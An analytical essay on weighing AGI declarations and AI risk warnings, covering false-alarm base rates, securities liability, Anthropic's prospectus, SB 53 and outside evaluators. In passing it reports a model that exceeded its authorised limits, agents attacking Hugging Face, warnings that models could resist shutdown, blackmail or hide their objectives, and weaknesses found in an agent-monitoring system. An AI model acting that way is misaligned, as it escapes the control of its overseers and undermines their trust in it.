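When an event is rare, most alarms are false, even those from a careful source. In this example 68 per cent are false, not far below the proportion for American tornado warnings. So someone who has warned of an AI disaster three times and been wrong twice may still be worth listening to. Judging how careful they are also requires knowing how often they could have raised an alarm and didn't.

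### Where the comparison with weather fails

People know within hours whether a tornado came, but no agreed event settles whether AGI has arrived. Suppose two people hear Brockman's announcement. One uses a loose definition and decides that he was right, while the other uses Marcus's list and decides that he was wrong. In the calculation above, careful and eager sources are equally good at detecting real events, so the first listener still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Brockman is careful. The second lowers it to 11 per cent. They reasoned equally well, but they will react differently to his next announcement.

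The declarations also came from different people. Huang's posts are weak evidence of whether Brockman is careful, and weaker evidence of whether an independent scientist is. But a listener who thinks of them all as "the AI industry" will let distrust of one affect their trust in the others. An alarm from a source known to be careful should raise belief to 32 per cent, but it raises belief only to 5.7 per cent if listeners confuse that source with one that has raised two false alarms. Scientists can therefore lose most of their influence because of what chief executives say.

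Unlike a false tornado alarm, a premature claim of AGI may accompany a large advance. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, but it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, which removes the model's record of its reasoning after each move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers called it the best model they had tested but said that it wasn't proof of AGI.

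Someone who rejected the AGI label and stopped reading would have missed all this, along with Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. That rating mattered more to anyone running a computer network than whether the model was AGI.

Finally, unlike a tornado warning, which tells people to take shelter, an AGI declaration usually doesn't call for any action, except perhaps buying something. If few people responded to Brockman's announcement, fatigue might have had little to do with it, since they had no obvious way to respond.

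### Do people trust AI companies less?

Surveys of trust in AI companies show different trends. In its *Trust Barometer* (2024), the public relations firm Edelman found that trust in them had fallen over five years from 61 to 53 per cent worldwide and from 50 to 35 per cent in the United States. Bentley University and Gallup found that the share of Americans who at least somewhat trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, when executives were talking about AGI more than ever.

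Pew Research Center (2025) found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among AI experts, who had presumably heard many more announcements, the figure was 55 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that hearing more announcements destroys trust, but it is weak because experts differ from the public in many other ways.

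These surveys measure whether people expect companies to behave responsibly, not whether repeated announcements have caused fatigue. Someone could doubt that companies will behave responsibly while believing everything they say about their models' abilities. Researchers could test for fatigue cheaply by showing half the participants the earlier declarations, showing everyone a new one, and comparing how many in each group believed it or wanted to read the evidence. They could also test whether participants who had seen the earlier declarations took a safety warning from an independent scientist less seriously.

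Share prices are the closest thing to a measure of how people reacted. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3 per cent after Huang's March claim. On the first trading day after his September post, they fell 2 per cent, but shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, thought investors were responding to OpenAI regaining the lead with Astra. They may have taken the model seriously while ignoring the word AGI.

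Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks interest rates are a better guide than share prices to how much growth investors expect from AI. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10 per cent, real rates should be near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but he attributes only some of that rise to spending on AI.

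Halperin also cites a study by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. He interprets this as disappointment. Yields could also fall because new models frighten investors into buying safe government bonds, which he considers possible too. But the study measured responses to models, not to AGI declarations. To find fatigue, researchers would have to show that the response shrank after each declaration that investors thought was false.

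### The warnings that nobody gives

Fear of raising a false alarm can do more harm than raising one. In November 1985 the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted, and mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero. Scientists had mapped the danger to the town weeks earlier. Voight concluded in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz Volcano Catastrophe* (1990) that the authorities delayed because they were unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

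A false alarm can make officials too eager to reassure people. *Scientists on Trial* (Hall, 2011) describes how Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, spread alarm in central Italy in March 2009 with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, a method seismologists rejected. As small tremors continued, the government called a meeting of experts, and a senior official told residents that there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila. The experts were right that Giuliani couldn't predict earthquakes, but that was no reason to tell people they were safe.

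People inside AI companies face a similar problem. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model will cause $100 million of damage, which a warning would prevent. The warning is worth $20 million on average, but there is an 80 per cent chance that it will delay a harmless product. Even if the model is dangerous, colleagues may never find out, because the warning will have prevented the damage. An employee who cares about their reputation may therefore keep quiet, although the company would be much better off if they spoke.

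People are also less likely to act on a warning when those around them stay calm. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let smoke into a room where volunteers were filling in a questionnaire. Of the volunteers who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two of the researchers' assistants sat with them and ignored it.

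*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the experiment to argue that a fire alarm is useful partly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish, and that nothing will do the same for AGI. Brockman's announcement supports this argument to some extent. He was president of a leading developer when he said that AGI was here, and experts still disagreed about whether his announcement meant anything.

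In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed past climate assessments and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes more often than overestimated them. They suggest that scientific norms of restraint lead researchers to err "on the side of least drama". AI researchers may have the same habit, which would fit Todd's finding that most experts underestimated recent progress, though those experts may simply have expected past trends to continue.

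Nobody knows how many warnings about AI have gone unspoken. Mills found people willing to describe their fears about unreleased models, so ridicule has not silenced everyone. Sceptics of AGI can also do damage if their reassurances turn out to be false. In October 2025, Marcus said that the trend of models reliably improving with size had already begun to fade. Eleven months later, OpenAI released Astra, which it describes as its largest training run so far.

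### Do early false alarms discredit later ones?

People who dismiss new warnings about AI often list old predictions of disaster that failed, an argument Alexander (2024) examines in *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument*. Such a list proves that people are sometimes wrongly afraid, which nobody disputes, but it is weak evidence of how often they are, because anyone can pick out the failures and leave out the warnings that came true.

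A false alarm is evidence about how reliable its source is, and only indirectly about the event. GPT-2 did little harm, but that is almost no evidence about how much harm a model seven years newer could do. A declaration can also be early without being baseless. Events that company leaders predicted have often happened late, so a listener who stopped paying attention when the deadline passed might have done so shortly before the event.

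The chance of the event can also rise while trust in the source falls. Suppose AI improvements raise the yearly chance of the event in the earlier calculation from 5 to 30 per cent. After an alarm from the source with two false alarms, the listener should now be 33 per cent sure that the event is happening, slightly more than the 32 per cent justified by a careful source's alarm when the event was rare.

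Almost all of that belief comes from the higher starting point, though, because the alarm raised the listener's estimate by only three percentage points. The same alarm from a source known to be careful would have raised it from 30 per cent to 79. The listener was right to distrust the source, but that distrust does far more harm now than it did when the event was unlikely.

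## What makes claims harder to distort

Listeners don't have to rely on a speaker's track record if someone else can punish false statements or check the facts behind them. In the United States, investors have the strongest protection of this kind, so a developer usually takes a greater legal risk by exaggerating to them than to anyone else. Protection against understatement is newer and weaker, and much of it depends on developers choosing to give outsiders access.

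### What a company may say about the future

American securities law penalises false or misleading statements of material fact, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Much of what executives say about AGI is too vague to count as a statement of material fact. Courts dismiss general optimism as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A remark like Masayoshi Son's, that AGI was coming "very, very soon", would probably count as puffery.

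A dated forecast is more specific, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a "safe harbour" for statements about the future. Investors can't win a lawsuit over such a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can still act.

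The Act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can also sue the company if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. They can recover at most the difference between what they paid, up to the offer price, and what the shares are worth when they sue. If Anthropic's shares had fallen from the offer price of $83 to $50 by then, buyers could recover up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion for all the shares in the public offering. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else, such as a general fall in AI shares, had caused part of the loss.

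In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission misleads investors. If a developer wrote in a prospectus that it believed it would build AGI within three years, while its own researchers forecast ten, investors would have a strong case. If the researchers had also forecast three years, the company could be wrong by decades without having broken the law.

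This distinction is almost the same as the one between an overstated forecast and a mistaken one. Once a court lets such a case proceed, the investors can also demand the internal documents needed to tell whether the forecast was overstated or mistaken.

The strictest rules apply only to the offering. Anthropic is now listed and can use the safe harbour, so its executives can make labelled forecasts about AGI on investor calls at less legal risk than in the prospectus. OpenAI has not listed. General anti-fraud rules cover its private share sales, but it hasn't had to publish a prospectus.

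### AI-washing cases

The SEC has so far acted against much simpler claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 for misdescribing how they used AI, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human contractors actually made.

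The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September. The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes them:

- GenesisAI, a start-up, claimed to run a marketplace for AI models. The SEC alleged that it was never commercially viable and that its waiting list of customers did not exist. The former chief executive agreed to repay $50,000 plus interest and to pay a $50,000 penalty.
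- Cryptoaiml advertised trading signals that were 98 per cent accurate. The SEC alleged that it had no genuine trading platform and made no trades.
- TSAI Pro rented out AI trading bots that, according to the SEC, did not exist.

The SEC described the last two as confidence scams, in which the operators befriended hundreds of small investors online and stole their money.

These penalties would mean little to a frontier developer. Anthropic took in $400,000 about every three minutes in the third quarter. More importantly, none of the cases concerned a forecast of AGI. Investigators can show that a company made no trades or had no waiting list, but they can't show in 2026 that AGI won't arrive in 2028.

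Companies could lose more money in private lawsuits. The Legal 500 reports that investors have filed more AI-related class actions each year, a trend that continued in 2026. They sue over claims about revenue, customer demand and what a company's technology can do. If Amodei repeated today that AI wrote 90 per cent of Anthropic's code when the usual measure showed about half, he would be making a claim about the present, which shareholders could test in court provided they could show that it mattered to the share price.

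On 30 October 2026, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures but did not intend to interfere with innovation. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove thinks the next cases could concern the industry's finances, such as suppliers' investments in their own customers. Even with clearer disclosure of such deals, investors wouldn't know whether AI was about to transform society.

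### What Anthropic told people who could sue

Anthropic's prospectus, part of a registration form called an S-1, became public on 26 October 2026. It shows how a developer describes transformative AI when buyers can sue over the wording. Journalists had been curious about this for weeks, and in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published in September, they tried drafting a risk factor about the end of civilisation.

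Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if it were misused or highly autonomous. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledged some of its own people share this concern. Amodei has been much more specific elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent and attaching a deadline to his September warning about AI seizing control of the internet. The warnings that Nolan, Boston 25 News and CBS News quote from the prospectus contain neither a probability nor a date.

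Anthropic's prospectus is more direct about recursive self-improvement than its June post, which Fortune described as a warning about where the technology was heading. In the post, Anthropic said that AI could not yet build its own successor unaided. It didn't claim otherwise to investors, but it told them as fact that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It also warned that models could pass their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Models had also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they behaved as intended might decline.

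Liability probably encouraged this directness. American appeals courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic would have risked a lawsuit by writing that AI might one day do its research. The same rule may help explain why it told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research, when its public risk report in August had said only that the speed-up was not yet twofold. Anthropic also had three more months of data by November, so the change doesn't prove that the August report understated the speed-up.

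Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger. He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it mostly treats making AI behave as intended as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks Anthropic made itself sound less willing to pay for safety than it is, presumably because investors would dislike the expense.

The opposite reading starts from the length of the warnings, which fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28 per cent. SpaceX's warnings fill 38 of more than 250 pages, or 15 per cent at most. Anthropic warns that models could "resist shutdown" or turn to blackmail, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs at the University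 of Florida, pointed out that long lists of risks are common.

Both readings can be right, because one is about the number of pages and the other, Mowshowitz's, is about the wording of a single danger, extinction. Many of the 93 pages cover computing supplies, large customers, data centres and a dispute with the Pentagon, so the page count is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic treats extinction. Anthropic would probably have worded that danger in much the same way if it had thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent instead of 25. Investors can infer that its lawyers considered the danger worth disclosing, but not how likely the company thinks it is.

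### Why a list of risks is a biased sample

Lawyers have good reason to include almost everything in a list of risks. Suppose an extra warning costs a company $100,000 by deterring a few buyers, while leaving it out would cost $1 billion in damages if the event occurred. The warning is worth including if the chance of the event is above one in 10,000. Readers of such a list can't tell a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 20 per cent, and anyone who counts the warnings will think the company is more worried than it is.

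The list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus is also incomplete. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic describes harms as potential costs to itself, not to the people who suffer them. He keeps a register of AI harms with 103 entries, assembled with the charity Oxfam. One pattern in it is that people rely too heavily on AI and lose their own skills. He says the prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions loss of skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else, which would fit its legal status as a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance profit against the public good.

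Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". The threat of lawsuits can therefore discourage candour as well as exaggeration. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely might say so less often if a plaintiff could quote him.

Spoken pitches to investors are harder for outsiders to examine. Anthropic began its roadshow, a series of meetings with potential buyers, on 10 November. Ghaffary and Forgash (2026) report in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* that Amodei said at one of these meetings, "We want to underpromise and overdeliver". Kiplinger (2026) interprets this as managing investors' expectations, and executives often say such things. Taken literally, though, the remark means that Anthropic intends to understate what it expects to deliver.

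Section 11 does nothing to discourage understated forecasts, because investors whose shares rise after one have no loss to recover. Shareholders who sold too cheaply because of a low forecast could still sue under the general anti-fraud rules, but they would have to prove intent or something close to it. Prospectus liability therefore pushes developers towards understating their prospects when they sell shares, which offsets some of the pressure to exaggerate.

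It also pushes forecasts out of the prospectus and into places where they are harder to check. Investors still need forecasts to decide what a company is worth. Vinn, Wang and Hu report in *Investors flock to Anthropic IPO but question durability of AI lead* that valuations of Anthropic depended on its 2028 revenue, which banks put at $270 billion to $280 billion, more than three times its annualized revenue at the end of October. One investor complained that Anthropic had not answered some questions in detail, and another said that bankers at a group meeting mostly read from prepared remarks. Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues report in *Growth-slowdown dynamics* that, in private meetings before the filing, the company had talked about curing diseases and played down competition from cheap Chinese models.

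### Laws against understatement

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is the closest equivalent to securities law for safety claims. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It also prohibits the largest developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

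The maximum fine may not be enough to deter misleading statements. In the earlier example, crossing a threshold cost a developer $500 million in security spending. If one misleading statement let it avoid that cost, it would save far more than the maximum fine, though the publicity might hurt it more than the fine would. The prohibition also covers only some kinds of understatement. A developer that told legislators AGI was twenty years away, while its own forecast was three, might not break the law unless the claim amounted to a statement about catastrophic risk or its framework.

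California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and their summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but it doesn't inspect the models. From 2027 it must publish a yearly report on incidents using anonymised and combined information, so readers won't learn which company had which problem.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which should let an outsider test a developer's claims. But if developers choose their own auditors, as listed companies do, an auditor that wants to be rehired will have a reason to be lenient. AI auditors would have no standard for measuring how much AI speeds up research, whereas financial auditors have detailed accounting standards and a regulator that inspects their work. The first audits may also come after OpenAI has built an automated researcher, which it aims to do by March 2028.

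The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for each company to have an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could hire another auditor or withdraw. But if a listed company falsely told investors that it was complying, they could sue over that statement. Securities law can therefore give some force to promises that are otherwise unenforceable, including a developer's safety policy.

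Employees can see much more than regulators. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to managers, the attorney general or federal authorities. The law doesn't protect them if they go to the press, and the public may never learn what they reported. An engineer who trains models and notices that progress has doubled isn't covered unless their job includes managing such risks. California's general whistleblower law covers other workers, but only when they report suspected legal violations.

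Employees have more to gain financially by exposing hype than by exposing a cover-up. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million, so someone who exposed a frontier developer's lies to investors might become rich. Exposing Delphia or Global Predictions would have earned nothing because their penalties were too small. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting that a developer has understated a danger.

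### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have produced the best evidence of understatement so far. METR reviewed both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Regulators and investors did not have the information to reach that conclusion.

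Anthropic chose METR and controlled what it could publish. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of METR's longer assessment of how fast the company was moving. METR received most of the data it asked for and conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive subjects. It then submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything. METR kept the right to say how much access it had received, that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

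That last right helps readers judge how far to trust a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not say this about its November report after Anthropic's cuts. Readers can therefore trust the earlier report's reasoning more, even though they can't see what was missing from either. METR conceded that the November report required the public to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

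Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said the missing details were commercially sensitive as well as useful to other developers. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains each cut. A government body with security clearance could read the full report without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, in which case the company would no longer decide what to reveal.

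An evaluator that needs a company's invitation might also soften its criticism to keep its access. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. Its record is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) publicly argued that an earlier Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and crude questions. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later.

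Anthropic may have had less to fear from METR than it seems. A finding that research is moving twice as fast worries regulators but pleases investors, and METR published it five days before the roadshow began, which looks convenient. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that the work began earlier in the year, before the company's call for embedded evaluators, and that METR reached its conclusions independently. Still, a developer will be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects them to find rapid progress than when it has told investors about progress it hasn't made.

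Evaluations also take time. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's review of the report's section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that cutoff. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in about 32. Embedded evaluators could work faster because they would already be inside the company. According to METR, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research needed only three weeks at OpenAI to find several new weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents.

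Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, is another possible check because it can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and he thinks it should next time.

### Acts that cost something

When nobody can check a claim, listeners can still look for costly signals. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, may be a recent example. Suppose the delay lasted a month and cost OpenAI 5 per cent of that month's revenue, or about $170 million. OpenAI was also raising about $15 billion from investors. If the decision raised its valuation by a little over 1 per cent, by making the company look responsible or its technology look formidable, the extra money from investors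 would have covered the cost.

There is no evidence that OpenAI made such a calculation. It may simply have wanted to avoid releasing a faulty product, especially two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In that case, shelving the model served the company better than releasing it would have, and even a developer with no interest in safety might have done the same.

Delaying a release is also a poor signal that a model is powerful. A developer gives up few sales by withholding a mediocre model but many by withholding an exceptional one. Delay therefore costs least for a company whose claim is false, the reverse of what a costly signal requires. It is better evidence that a company takes safety seriously, provided the company has something valuable to withhold.

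Anthropic's calls to slow down have a similar weakness. Several investors told Hirsch and colleagues that the company could keep growing even if it slowed some of its research, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that are still early in using AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Amodei went further on listing day and promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. He did not make this promise conditional on competitors, whereas Mowshowitz understands the prospectus to say that Anthropic will slow down only with the rest of the industry. But Anthropic itself will decide when it is confident, so it would be hard to prove that it had broken the promise.

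In an interview the same day, Amodei compared AI progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and suggested driving it at 90, or one and a half times the old speed. Two weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was moving at about twice its old speed, which would be 120 in Amodei's analogy. The comparison suggests that Anthropic could make the promise testable by naming a maximum speed and letting METR measure it. It doesn't show that Amodei was breaking his word, since the 90 was only part of an analogy.

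Anthropic's spending commitments had risen to nearly $901 billion by mid-November, according to Ghaffary and Forgash. Only about $71 billion of that, or 8 per cent, is due by the end of September 2027. The company will therefore learn much more about AI's progress before it has to pay most of the money, so the total is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe than its size suggests.

Employees can send a stronger signal by resigning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Few people would give up such valuable shares to support a claim they thought was false, so his departure is good evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere employees can be mistaken about the future.

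Insiders' share sales may eventually provide better evidence of whether they believe their own forecasts. Directors and senior executives of listed companies have to report their trades within two business days, so the public can now see whether Anthropic's leaders sell while making bold forecasts. Joel Shulman, an investor who declined to buy at the IPO, told Kiplinger that some insiders other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. If founders aren't allowed to sell, keeping their shares isn't evidence of confidence. Sales can be ambiguous too, since people also sell to spread their risks, give to charity or follow a schedule they set months earlier.

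### The claims nobody checks

The table matches the main distortions with the best check available on each.

| Distortion | Best check | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim to investors about present abilities or sales | Lawsuits and SEC penalties | Puffery |
| A forecast that the company doesn't believe | Internal documents that come out in court | Sincere but biased forecasts |
| Understating the current pace of research | Evaluators with internal data | Developers that invite nobody |
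| Silence about internal models | Confidential reports to California, and whistleblowers | Whatever the developer leaves out and no employee reports |
| Announcing AGI without defining it | None | Almost everything |
| A government's claims about its own or a rival's progress | Intelligence, leaks and tests of public models | Secret programmes and private estimates |

Nearly all of these checks fail to catch motivated belief. An executive who has convinced himself of an early date will pass a test of sincerity, and his internal documents may match his claims because his staff have convinced themselves too. Evaluators can correct his account of how fast research is moving now, but not his forecast, which depends on obstacles that nobody has met yet. METR saw no serious bottlenecks for the next 12 months but had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment.

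The largest gap in these safeguards is claims by governments. Shareholders can't sue a president for exaggerating his country's lead, and SB 53 applies to developers, not to officials who repeat their claims. Outside evaluators have no access to a government's private estimates of when AGI will arrive, and the government can classify evidence that contradicts its public claims.

The American agencies that could police companies' claims belong to a government with its own stake in those claims. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves, but it can hurt companies that displease it. In February it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal court ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September an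 appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to Nolan. Although the dispute wasn't about forecasts, a developer that had watched it might hesitate to publicly contradict an official claim about American or Chinese progress.

Congress can check government claims by demanding documents and testimony from officials as well as companies. Satellite images of data centres and tests of open Chinese models also provide some evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union could eventually count each other's missiles because missiles are large and both sides agreed on what one was. But governments have not agreed on what AGI is, and a satellite image of a data centre can suggest how much electricity it uses but can't show what its models can do.
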